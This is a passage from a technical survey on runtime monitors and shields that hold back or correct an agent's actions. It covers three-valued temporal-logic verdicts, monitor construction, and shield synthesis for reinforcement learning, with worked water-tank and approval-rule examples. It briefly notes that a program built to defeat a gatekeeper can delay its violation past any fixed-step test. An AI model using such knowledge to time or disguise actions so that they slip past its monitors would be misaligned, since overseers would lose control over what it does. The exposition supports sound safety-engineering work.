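If the rule covers only a program's first T steps, a gatekeeper can decide every case in advance by running the program for T steps. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Any gatekeeper that answers in much less than T steps is wrong about such a program. In the worst case, an advance check that is always right therefore takes about as much computation as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the forbidden operation can be blocked.

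Ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random instruction sequences are a poor guide to what a deployed agent would write, though, and a program written to defeat the gatekeeper can delay its violation until after any test with a fixed number of steps.

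The distinction between programs and actions matters when an agent's single action is to submit a script. If the shield can inspect only the request to run the script, then like the gatekeeper it must refuse or hold back some harmless scripts to ensure that it never passes a harmful one. If it can intercept the script's operations as they occur, it can let the script start and block only the forbidden operation.

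## The unresolved verdict in temporal logic, from 2006

A monitor that holds events back needs a verdict on an unfinished run. *Monitoring of real-time properties* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2006) defined such verdicts precisely in temporal logic and gave a procedure for turning a written rule into a monitor. Its three verdicts fit the office assistant's approval rule exactly but cause problems for the water tank.

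### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a language for rules about infinite traces. At each moment of a trace, every basic statement, such as "the level is in range" or "a message goes out", is either true or false. Besides "not", "and" and "or", the logic has operators that refer to later moments:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next moment.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later moment.
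- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later moment.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

The tank's invariant is G (in range). "Every request is eventually answered" is G (request → F answer), where the arrow means "if, then".

The formula "not send U approve" is too strict for the approval rule because it requires an approval to come eventually, which the rule doesn't. The full formula is (not send U approve) or G (not send).

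### Three verdicts on a prefix

As before, a rule is satisfied if every infinite continuation of the prefix obeys it, violated if none does, and unresolved otherwise. A prefix with the verdict "satisfied" is called a good prefix, and one with the verdict "violated" is called a bad prefix.

Earlier definitions for finite traces had only two values. Under a weak reading, a rule counted as true if nothing had violated it yet, and under a strong reading only if the prefix already proved it. Bauer and colleagues object that each reading misleads in some cases. For "p never happens", the weak reading gives "true" although the next event may break the rule. It also gives "true" for the approval rule after the manager has approved, when nothing can break the rule any more. A shield must be able to distinguish these two situations.

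In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart named the two principles behind the definition. Impartiality means that a monitor never gives a definite verdict while some continuation could still contradict it. Anticipation means that it gives one as soon as all continuations agree. For a shield, impartiality ensures that an output released on "satisfied" was not released too early. If the shield checks the trace with the proposed event added, anticipation lets it recognise and refuse the event that would make a violation inevitable.

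The verdict on a compound rule does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, compare "F a or F not a" with "F b or F not c". Before the first event, all four parts are unresolved. The first compound is already satisfied, because a must be either true or false at the first moment, but the second is unresolved. So no truth table can combine two unresolved verdicts correctly.

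This affects shields that run one small monitor for each rule. Suppose one rule requires sending a report in the next step and another forbids sending any message in that step. Each monitor returns "unresolved", but a single monitor for both rules would return "violated" at once because no continuation can obey both. For safety properties, separate monitors still catch every violation, but they may catch it later, perhaps after an irreversible action.

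Bauer and colleagues concluded that one cannot define the three verdicts part by part. Amjad and colleagues show that one can, by assigning each formula two sets of traces, those that establish it and those that refute it. They treat "unresolved" as the absence of a verdict, not as a third truth value. On this reading, an unresolved rule isn't half satisfied or moderately safe, and its being unresolved doesn't indicate how the run will turn out.

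### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor in six steps:

1. Take the formula φ and its negation, not φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if some path through the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which it can still accept some infinite trace.
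4. Make the marked states the accepting states, and let the automata read finite prefixes. The automaton for φ now accepts exactly the prefixes that some continuation can turn into a run that obeys the rule. The automaton for the negation accepts exactly the prefixes that some continuation can turn into a violation.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each prefix leads to one state.
6. Run the two automata side by side, attach a verdict to each pair of states, and merge the pairs that behave alike.

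If both automata accept the prefix, the run can still either obey or break the rule, so the verdict is unresolved. If only the automaton for φ accepts, no continuation can break the rule, so the verdict is satisfied. If only the automaton for the negation accepts, the verdict is violated. The two automata cannot both reject, since every infinite run either obeys the rule or breaks it.

For the approval rule, assume that each step of the trace contains one event. The automaton for the rule waits in its initial state as long as neither an approval nor a message occurs. An approval takes it to a state where it accepts anything. It has no transition for a message that comes before the approval, so it rejects any prefix that contains one. The automaton for the negation also waits at first, but an unapproved message takes it to the state where it accepts anything, and it rejects once an approval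 has come. Side by side, they form a machine with three states:

| State | Verdict | On an approval | On a sent message | On any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Unresolved | Go to "Approved" | Go to "Broken" | Stay |
| Approved | Satisfied | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Broken | Violated | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Here are two traces that contain the same three events in a different order:

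| Step | Trace A | Verdict | Trace B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No event yet | Unresolved | No event yet | Unresolved |
| 1 | Assistant drafts a message | Unresolved | Assistant drafts a message | Unresolved |
| 2 | Manager approves | Satisfied | Message goes out | Violated |
| 3 | Message goes out | Satisfied | Manager approves | Violated |

In trace A, a shield could hold the message until step 2 and then switch off the monitor, because the verdict can no longer change. Trace B can occur only if the message reaches the client without passing through the shield.

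Bauer and colleagues obtain the same three states for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. Unlike the approval rule, their rule also requires the initialisation to happen. The monitors are still identical, because the two kinds of rule disagree only about a run in which neither event ever occurs, and no finite prefix can show that neither will occur. If a monitor returns "unresolved" forever, the run therefore satisfies the approval rule but violates the stricter one.

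Steps 2 and 5 can each increase the size exponentially, so a formula of length n can produce a monitor with up to roughly 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Merging states in step 6 yields the smallest deterministic machine for the rule, but for some rules even that machine is large. The implementation that Bauer and colleagues describe avoids the increase in step 5 by keeping the automata from step 4 as they are and tracking, while the system runs, the set of states that each automaton could be in.

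Formula progression does not require building an automaton. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The approval rule stays the same until an approval makes it "true" or an unapproved message makes it "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives the same verdicts as the definition, provided that the monitor recognises every formula that is always true or always false. Recognising them all can take a lot of computation. A faster but less thorough simplifier may not recognise that "X a or X not a" is certain to hold until one event later. In a shield, such a simplifier never causes a wrong definite verdict, but the shield may detect a violation too late to prevent it.

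### Why an invariant never becomes satisfied

The tank's invariant has no good prefix, because a level that has always been in range could still go out of range at the next moment. A shield that releases an output only on "satisfied" therefore never releases anything. Adding the proposed command to the trace before evaluating it doesn't help, because the extended trace is still a finite prefix.

Withholding every command also fails to keep the tank's level in range. Suppose the tank contains 50 litres, the inlet is closed, and the shield withholds every command to open it. If the drain removes a litre each second, the tank is empty after 50 seconds. The shield has then caused a verdict of "violated", the only definite verdict the monitor can ever return.

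In the short abstract *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart note that monitoring a safety property that the system never violates yields infinitely many inconclusive results. This is true of invariants but not of all safety properties. The approval rule is a safety property, but it becomes satisfied as soon as the manager approves. For a withholding shield, it matters whether the rule has a good prefix, and an invariant such as the tank's has none.

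A prefix is good for "A and B" only if it is good for A and good for B, so one invariant in a set of rules prevents the combined formula from ever being "satisfied". Suppose a designer joins the approval rule to "the mailbox never exceeds its quota" and monitors them as a single formula. The verdict will not be "satisfied" even after the manager has approved, and a shield that waited for that verdict would hold every message forever. With a separate monitor for each rule, the designer can use "satisfied" as the condition for release under the approval rule and a different condition under the quota.

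### Judging the step instead of the whole run

For safety properties, a shield only needs to check whether each next step breaks the rule, since every infinite run that breaks the rule has a bad prefix. Bauer and colleagues point out that if the monitor for a safety property never reaches "violated", the run satisfies the property. A shield that blocks every step that would create a bad prefix therefore keeps the whole run within the rule, as long as it controls the events that can break the rule.

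A designer can build this into a shield in two ways. One is to keep the formula and have the shield add the proposed step to the trace, then release the output unless the verdict is "violated". The other is to rewrite the rule so that it refers only to the past and present. "The level is always in range" becomes "the level has been in range at every moment up to now", and the approval rule becomes "if a message goes out now, an approval has already come". Rules of this form are either true or false at each moment. As Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) note in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, a monitor can always check properties about the past or current state.

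The past-tense approval rule can still use a third verdict. At 9:00 it forbids sending the message, but a later event may make sending it permissible. If the manager hasn't replied yet, an approval may still come and the shield should hold the message. If the manager has given a final refusal, the shield should discard the message. For a shield that judges steps, a useful meaning of "unresolved" is therefore "not permitted now, but a later event could permit it". This meaning is less useful in the tank, where the controller makes a fresh proposal every second and the shield gains nothing by storing an old one.

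Checking each step does not guarantee that a run will satisfy a rule that is not a safety property. Bauer and colleagues give the formula "((p or q) U r) or G p". Suppose p means the assistant is in draft mode, q means it is in review mode, and r means its work has been signed off. A run that stays in draft mode forever satisfies the rule, but one that stays in review mode forever violates it. The verdict remains unresolved throughout both runs, so a shield that blocks only when the verdict is "violated" lets the review-mode run continue indefinitely.

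A step can also be harmless in itself but make a later violation unavoidable, as when the inlet opens at 95 litres and cannot close again in time. A monitor based on the formula alone cannot detect this, because the verdicts take into account every possible continuation, including sequences of levels that the pipes could never produce. Bollig instead defines the monitor relative to a model of the system and to what an observer can see of it, so that only continuations within the model count.

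A monitor can reach some verdicts earlier if it has a model of the system. If the assistant's mail account closes for good at 17:00 and no message has gone out by then, a monitor whose model includes the closure can declare the approval rule satisfied. But even with a perfect model of the tank, the verdict is unresolved after the inlet opens at 95 litres. If the inlet adds 1 litre each second and the drain removes 1, the level stays constant, so some continuations obey the invariant and others don't. The three verdicts don't distinguish between what the controller can choose and what it has to accept from the drain, but the shields that researchers developed for reinforcement learning do.

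### Rules that a monitor can never settle

A monitor for the rule "every request is eventually answered" always returns "unresolved". After any prefix, the system may go on to answer every request, or it may leave one open forever, so the rule has no good or bad prefixes.

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no further events can lead to a definite verdict, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. For the request rule, every prefix is ugly. The tank's invariant is monitorable, because after any prefix the level could still leave the range and settle the matter. Monitorability is thus the wrong test for a shield that waits for "satisfied", as a comparison of five rules makes clear:

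| Rule | Can it become satisfied? | Can it become violated? | Monitorable? | Effect of withholding until "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level is always in range | No | Yes | Yes | The shield never releases anything |
| Nothing goes out before an approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | It releases after an approval |
| An approval comes at some point | Yes | No | Yes | It releases after an approval |
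| An approval comes within the first ten steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | It releases or halts by step ten |
| Every request is eventually answered | No | No | No | It never releases anything |

Only the rule with the ten-step limit is certain to get a definite verdict in every run. Amjad and colleagues call such rules strongly monitorable, and prove that a rule is strongly monitorable exactly when both it and its negation are safety properties. A designer who wants to ensure that no output waits forever should check that the rule is strongly monitorable, or add a time limit after which the shield stops waiting for a verdict.

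A rule can also count as monitorable even if part of it is never checked. For example, "the level is always in range and every request is eventually answered" is monitorable because the level could still leave the range after any prefix, but an unanswered request never affects the verdict.

Mascle and colleagues report that 44% of the formulas in an experiment by Bauer and colleagues were not monitorable. Some of these rules still allow useful checks, and Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) argue in *Towards Partial Monitoring* for building partial monitors for them. Amjad and colleagues give an example of the form "X b or G F a", which could stand for "either the second event is a log-in, or the backup runs infinitely often". The rule is satisfied if the second event is a log-in, but if it is anything else, no later event can settle the rule.

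A monitor for this rule therefore has two states with the verdict "unresolved", one in which waiting may help and one in which it can't. The construction by Bauer and colleagues distinguishes them, so a shield can pass the held output to an operator or switch to a fallback when the monitor enters the second state. Some earlier monitors merged this state with the satisfied one because the monitor could never report a violation from either. This does no harm if the monitor only raises alarms, but a shield that released outputs in the merged state would release them even though the rule might still be broken.

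A deadline can also make a definite verdict possible. The rule "every request is answered within ten minutes" becomes violated once ten minutes pass without an answer, because nothing that happens later can change that. It still can't become satisfied, since another request may always come. Bauer and colleagues extended the three verdicts and the monitor construction to such timed rules in their 2006 paper. The timed construction is considerably harder, partly because a rule may mention the time until the next event of some type, which can't be determined until that event occurs.

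### Splitting the unresolved verdict

In a 2008 paper, Bauer and colleagues proposed RV-LTL, a logic that replaces "unresolved" with two verdicts, "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". When the three-valued verdict is unresolved, the monitor chooses between these two by evaluating the property as if the run had ended at the last event. An "eventually" that has not come true then counts as false, and an "always" that nothing has broken counts as true. The two definite verdicts keep their meaning because the monitor uses this method only in unresolved cases.

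For the request rule, the verdict is "presumably violated" while a request is waiting and "presumably satisfied" otherwise. If a request arrives, the system answers it, and another request arrives, the verdict changes from "presumably violated" to "presumably satisfied" and back. To produce these verdicts, Bauer and colleagues run the three-valued monitor alongside one for finite traces and combine their outputs.

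The new verdicts correspond to "satisfied so far" and "violated so far" in the enforcement monitors of Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, which release held events on the first verdict and keep holding them on the second. *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (2014) calls these verdicts "currently true" and "currently false", and notes that a safety property never receives "currently false". The tank's invariant is "presumably satisfied" until the level leaves the range, so a shield that includes the proposed step in its check and releases on this verdict acts the same as one that releases on any verdict except "violated". RV-LTL states the condition for release directly, though it gives the shield no additional information here.

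Careless use of the new verdicts would be dangerous with the approval rule. At 9:00 nobody has sent anything, so if the run ended there the assistant would have obeyed the rule, and the verdict on the current trace is "presumably satisfied". A shield that released messages on this verdict would send the unapproved message. A shield that added the message to the trace would get the verdict "violated", and an enforcement monitor would halt the run. The designer wanted the shield to hold the message until the manager replies, which neither shield does.

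The enforcement monitor does hold the message if the designer writes the rule as "either no message is ever sent, or an approval comes at some point", which leaves out the order of events. When the assistant proposes a message, the verdict on the trace with that message added is "presumably violated", because an approval can still satisfy the rule, and the monitor holds the message. When the manager approves, the verdict becomes "satisfied" and the monitor releases the message. The message therefore takes effect after the approval, although the formula doesn't require that order. In its plain form, the monitor would also hold everything else the assistant proposed while it waited.

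The formula, the trace on which the monitor evaluates it and the response to each verdict therefore have to fit together. Withholding an action on "unresolved" works for the approval rule as first written if the monitor reads only events that have taken effect, but the same policy blocks every action on the tank. Releasing an action on "presumably satisfied" works for the tank's invariant, within the limits of a one-step check, but under the approval rule it lets the first message out unless the monitor adds the proposal to the trace.

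In RV-LTL, "presumably" does not express a probability, and later events can reverse the verdict any number of times. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a flashing light that must be on infinitely often. A light that keeps flashing satisfies this rule, but RV-LTL gives "presumably satisfied" if the light was on at the last observation and "presumably violated" if it was off. A shield that relied on this verdict would release or withhold the same output depending on when it checked. In the agent shield of Kekatos and colleagues, "presumably" means instead that the component that assessed the evidence may be wrong.

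Later work tries to base the presumption on more than the last event. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) identifies the main disadvantage of the three-valued logic as how often the verdict is inconclusive, and uses earlier observations in the same trace to predict how the run will continue. According to Mascle and colleagues, the method compares how long a continuation would have to be to satisfy the rule with how long it would have to be to violate it. This could help a shield decide whether to keep waiting or call an operator, but it cannot justify releasing an irreversible action, because a system may not continue to behave as it has so far.

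Mascle and colleagues refine the verdict "violated", which matters for what a shield does after a breach. In their example, a drone must remain stable throughout its mission but wobbles during take-off because of bad weather. An ordinary monitor returns "violated" for the rest of the flight. Their monitor gives a separate three-valued verdict on each of four versions of the rule. Once the drone has steadied, "always stable" is violated, "stable from some point on" and "stable infinitely often" are unresolved, and "stable at least once" is satisfied.

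All the formulas from the earlier experiment are monitorable under this scheme, including the 44% that were not monitorable before. The additional definite answers concern weaker versions of each rule, so they don't establish that the original rule holds. But they can justify a milder response than a permanent halt, such as handing control to a fallback during the wobble and returning it afterwards. The shield would need its own test for when to return control, because "stable from some point on" stays unresolved however long the drone flies steadily.

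## Shields in reinforcement learning, from 2015

Shield synthesis automatically constructs a shield from a written rule. It treats the controller and its environment as opponents in a game and computes in advance the states from which the controller can always stay safe. The shield then corrects the controller's outputs during the run.

### Correcting an output without stopping the run

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify or that contain bought-in components. Such a design has to produce an output at every time step, so its shield cannot halt the run, as Schneider's monitors do, or hold an output in a buffer until later events justify it, as edit automata do. The shield has to supply a permitted output in the same step, without knowing the next input.

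Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. Correctness is the same as soundness. Minimum interference is stricter than transparency, because the shield may change an output only when necessary, and then as little as possible.

Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must briefly have red before green passes from one road to the other. The first two rules need no memory, so a small table of corrections is enough to enforce them. The third makes the choice of correction matter. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller asks for green on both roads. The shield can leave the farm road on green or show red on both. If the controller then asks for green on the highway alone, a shield that chose red on both can pass the request at once,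 but one that kept the farm road on green has to overrule the controller again because both roads must first show red.

The shield can't determine which permitted output the controller should have given, so it tracks every possibility and counts a second error only if the next output fits none of them. A "k-stabilizing" shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row after an error. If a second error occurs during this recovery, the 2015 shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to limit its corrections. For some rules, no such k exists. "Admissible" shields, a later variant, guarantee the fastest recovery where such a k exists, and otherwise choose the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the controller's later outputs are favorable.

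Much of this machinery is unnecessary for a learned policy that chooses each action from the current state. After the shield corrects an action, the policy receives the resulting state and chooses its next action from that. A hardware design may instead update its internal state as if its own output had taken effect.

### From a written rule to a safety game

The traffic-light shield needs no model of the traffic, because its rules concern only the lights and the emergency signal. The tank is different. If the level could jump by any amount in a second, no shield could protect it, so the shield needs some knowledge of how fast the level can change. Alshiekh and colleagues add this knowledge and build the shield in five steps:

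1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton.
2. Describe the environment by a second automaton, the abstraction.
3. Combine the two into a safety game.
4. Compute the winning region, the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe whatever the environment does.
5. Allow an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

A safety automaton reads the trace one step at a time and moves to an error state when the trace breaks the rule. For the tank, the rule in temporal logic has four parts:

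- G (level > 0)
- G (level < 100)
- G ((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))
- G ((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The last two parts require the inlet to keep its new position for two more steps after a switch. The automaton therefore has to track the inlet's position and how much longer it must stay there.

The abstraction reads actions together with coarse observations, such as the level to the nearest litre. It must accept every sequence that the real environment can produce, and it may accept others. For the tank, it records how much the drain and the inlet can change the level each second. It doesn't need probabilities, and it can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as how the tank's energy use depends on the level, which nobody knows exactly.

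Each state of the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. In every round, the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the play never reaches the error state. Since the environment counts as an opponent, the shield must handle the worst sequence of events that the abstraction permits, however unlikely. Later shields use probabilities to relax this requirement.

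To find the winning region, start with the set W₀ of all states in which the rule is unbroken. Then repeat one operation:

Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ from which, whatever the environment does, the controller has an action that leads back into Wₙ.

Each round removes the states that have no safe action left. This can leave other states without a safe action, and the next round removes those. The computation stops when a round removes nothing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same procedure as growing a set of dangerous states, and notes that it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

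### The tank's winning region

For the whole-litre tank, a state consists of the level, the inlet's position, and a timer giving the number of further seconds for which the inlet must stay as it is. One second after a switch, the timer is at 2. It then falls to 1 and then to 0, when the controller can switch again. With 99 permitted levels, two positions and three timer values, W₀ has 594 states.

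The first round removes the states in which a locked inlet can take the level out of range within a second. If the inlet is locked open, these are levels 98 and 99, since 2 more litres would bring the tank to at least 100. If it is locked closed, only level 1 goes. The second round removes states that can lead to one of these while the inlet is still locked, which are levels 96 and 97 with two seconds of "open" to go and level 2 with two seconds of "closed" to go. The third round removes nothing. Nine states have gone, and the remaining 585 form the winning region:

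| Inlet | Further seconds it must stay so | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |

The shield's rules follow from this table. If the controller opens the inlet at 93 litres, the level one second later is at most 95 with two seconds to go, which is still in the winning region. At 94 it could be 96, which is not. Put differently, opening commits the tank to a rise of up to 6 litres, so it is safe only at 93 or below. Closing commits the tank to a fall of up to 3 litres, so it is safe only at 4 or above. Alshiekh and colleagues arrive at the same two limits for their tank, whose game has 602 states. When the controller is free to switch, the shield allows the following:

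| Inlet now | Level | Permitted choices |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open it |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Open it or leave it closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | Leave it closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | Leave it open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Close it or leave it open |
| Open | 98 to 99 | Close it |

The controller always has at least one permitted choice, and over most of the range both are permitted. The shield now clearly rejects the proposal to open the inlet at 95 litres. Among the runs that a three-valued monitor leaves unresolved, the winning region separates those that the controller can still keep safe from those in which safety depends on luck.

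### What the shield guarantees

The shield is correct because the run starts in the winning region and, from every state there, whatever the environment does next, some action keeps the run in that region. The shield therefore always has an action to offer, and the run never reaches the error state as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows.

The shield sometimes refuses an action that would have done no harm, so minimum interference needs a more careful statement. For example, closing the inlet at 3 litres does no harm if the drain removes nothing for three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every refused action there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action creates a real chance of a violation that no later choice can remove. A shield that must be safe in all such environments can't allow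 the action, so no safe shield for that abstraction is more permissive. A shield with a more exact abstraction could allow more actions. If an engineer established that the inlet never adds more than 5 litres in three seconds, opening it at 94 litres would be safe.

Suppose a fault lets 3 litres into the tank in one second. The abstraction contains no such step, so the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as won for the controller from then on. As defined, the shield now allows every action. This is reasonable in a proof, since a shield can guarantee safety only in environments that fit its model. In a real tank it is the wrong response, because a reading that contradicts the model is a good reason for more caution. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls for a fallback when a run leaves the winning region, and a designer would do well to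 trigger the same fallback when an observation contradicts the abstraction.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act at two points in the loop between a learning agent and its environment. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. At 95 litres with the inlet closed, the pre-shield offers only "leave it closed". If the agent chooses "open", the post-shield substitutes "leave it closed". Both shields use the same winning region and give the same guarantee.

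With a pre-shield, the agent makes the final choice among the safe actions, but the learning algorithm must handle a list of options that changes at every step. Several common algorithms have "masked" versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no masked version.

A post-shield also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, and the policy needs no information about the shield. However, the replacement action may be a poor one for the agent's task, because the basic construction uses an arbitrary but fixed safe action for each situation. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe one and picks its own only if every action on the list is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also suggests picking the safe action most similar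 to the one the agent proposed.

Replacing an action also complicates learning. When the shield changes "open" to "leave it closed", the agent has to credit the next second's reward to leaving the inlet closed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways of treating the refused proposal. The agent can record a penalty for it and so learn not to open the inlet in that situation. Or it can record the same reward as for the replacement, but then training doesn't discourage it from proposing "open", because the shield makes the proposal harmless. Neither method ensures that the final policy is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

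### Learning under a shield

A penalty can discourage an unsafe action, but usually only after the agent has tried it. With a shield in place from the start, the agent can explore without ever breaking the rule, if the model is right. It may also learn faster, because it spends no time in situations it should avoid. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that this helps most when rewards are rare. It also warns that a shield can slow learning, because an agent can learn something general about its task from unsafe states, and that a restrictive shield may keep the agent from finding the best policy.

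Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge on an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs carry over to shielded learning, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. The argument has conditions:

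- The agent must observe the state of the shield as well as that of the environment.
- When a post-shield picks a replacement of its own, it must pick it in a fixed way. It may choose at random, but the probabilities for a given situation must not change over time.

The first condition matters for the tank. At 50 litres with the inlet open, the controller may be free to close the inlet or may have to wait two more seconds. If it sees only the level and the inlet's position, it cannot tell these two situations apart, although the same proposal has different effects in them. The agent does not need the shield's state if the rule is a plain invariant and the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction.

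The policy the agent converges on is the best one available under the shield, which can be worse than the best policy without it. The proofs also don't help much with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, because its algorithms generally aren't guaranteed to converge even without a shield.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. Computing each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took about 2 seconds or less on a desktop computer.

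A robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order in two grid worlds, one of 9 by 9 cells and one of 15 by 9. It had to avoid walls and, in the larger grid, a moving opponent. In the smaller grid, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for every pair of state and action. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for refused ones found the best route. Agents that submitted a single action, or received penalties, settled on worse routes. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions was the only one that never reached the top reward.

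In the second setting, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. At each step, it moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The learner was a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network. With the shield, the car learned faster and never crashed, whereas without it the car was still crashing at the end of training.

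The third setting was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and prevented it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The agent broke neither rule and scored about the same as it did without the shield. In the fourth setting, the water tank, two learning algorithms reached an optimal policy both with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

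These results show that a shield need not impair learning, but the conditions were favourable. In the grid worlds, the abstraction matched the environment exactly. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would have to rely on sensors.

### Training with the shield or adding it later

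An operator with a finished policy may want to add a shield only when the policy goes into use. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) measured how much performance is lost by doing this. Unlike Alshiekh and colleagues, they use "pre-shielding" to mean that the shield is active during training and "post-shielding" to mean that it is added only afterwards.

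Brorholt and colleagues compared agents without a shield, agents trained without one and shielded afterwards, and agents trained under one. The five test systems were a random walk, a bouncing ball that the agent had to keep in motion, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. The first two kinds of agent received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for unsafe behaviour during training. The researchers repeated each training ten times and evaluated each agent on 1,000 runs.

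Higher penalties made the unshielded agents safer, but did not guarantee safety. The unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs of all, at the price of violations. Between the two kinds of shielded agent, those trained under the shield did better. The difference was large for the car, which had to follow as closely as possible without a collision. Since the late shield often had several safe actions to choose from, Brorholt and colleagues also tried different ways of making that choice:

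| Agent and choice of replacement | Average cost | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded after training, random choice | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Shielded after training, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Shielded after training, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shielded after training, agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Trained under the shield | 6,912 | Not applicable |

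The choice of replacement changed the cost by about 5% at most, whereas training under the shield reduced it by 39%. A policy trained without the shield may depend on actions that the shield will block, so each block leaves it in a situation where it has no good plan. An agent trained under the shield learns only plans that the shield allows. For an operator who can't retrain a purchased system, this comparison suggests that a shield added after training can still provide safety, but perhaps with a considerable loss of performance.

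These systems have continuous states, such as the height and speed of a ball, so the game would have infinitely many states. Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and play the game on the cells. They find which cells an action can lead to by simulating it from evenly spaced points in each cell. For the ball, with 3.6 million cells and four points per dimension, this took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a method that computes provably complete sets of successors.

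The faster method can miss a transition, so its shields have no strict guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues tested them by running an agent that acted at random for a million episodes, because a trained agent might rarely challenge the shield. They found an unsafe run when they used only two points per dimension and larger cells, but none with four points, which gives 99% confidence that at least 99.9999% of such runs are safe.

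### Where shielding stood in 2025

The demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* have the same form as the early experiments, but use newer learning algorithms. In one, a drone learns to deliver packages in a grid while a second drone flies about. The shield treats the second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision, so its guarantee holds however that drone behaves. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward after many collisions.

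Shields can now handle models with billions of states, partly because designers leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. According to the article, models of this size are still too small for many real applications. Researchers first applied shields to computer games, and only recently to robots and self-driving cars. They have also extended shields to continuous systems and groups of agents, although most verification problems for groups that act without central control are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

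The winning region is sometimes empty because a sufficiently hostile environment could always force a violation. In that case, no shield can give an absolute guarantee, and the designer has to weaken the rule or accept some risk. The first open problem the article lists is how to obtain a reliable model of the world.

### Shields that also enforce eventual goals

A shield that only prevents collisions allows a drone to hover over its depot forever. Adding the rule "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is difficult because no finite prefix of a run violates it, so a shield that intervenes only when necessary would never intervene.

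A safety shield can stop a system from ever meeting a goal that it would have met without the shield. Suppose a controller has to serve two clients, but must never serve both at once. The controller outputs "serve both" at every step, and the shield always changes this to "serve client 2". The safety rule holds at every step, but client 1 is never served.

A partial solution is to block only the actions that make the goal impossible, such as draining the battery far from any charger, and leave the other choices to the agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this can suffice if the agent occasionally tries every permitted action. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) also steer the agent towards its goal. Their shields, called STARs, adjust the probabilities with which an agent randomly chooses its actions during the run.

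A STAR starts from a "strategy template", which an algorithm computes from the goal and the graph of possible moves. The template restricts the agent's actions in three ways:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
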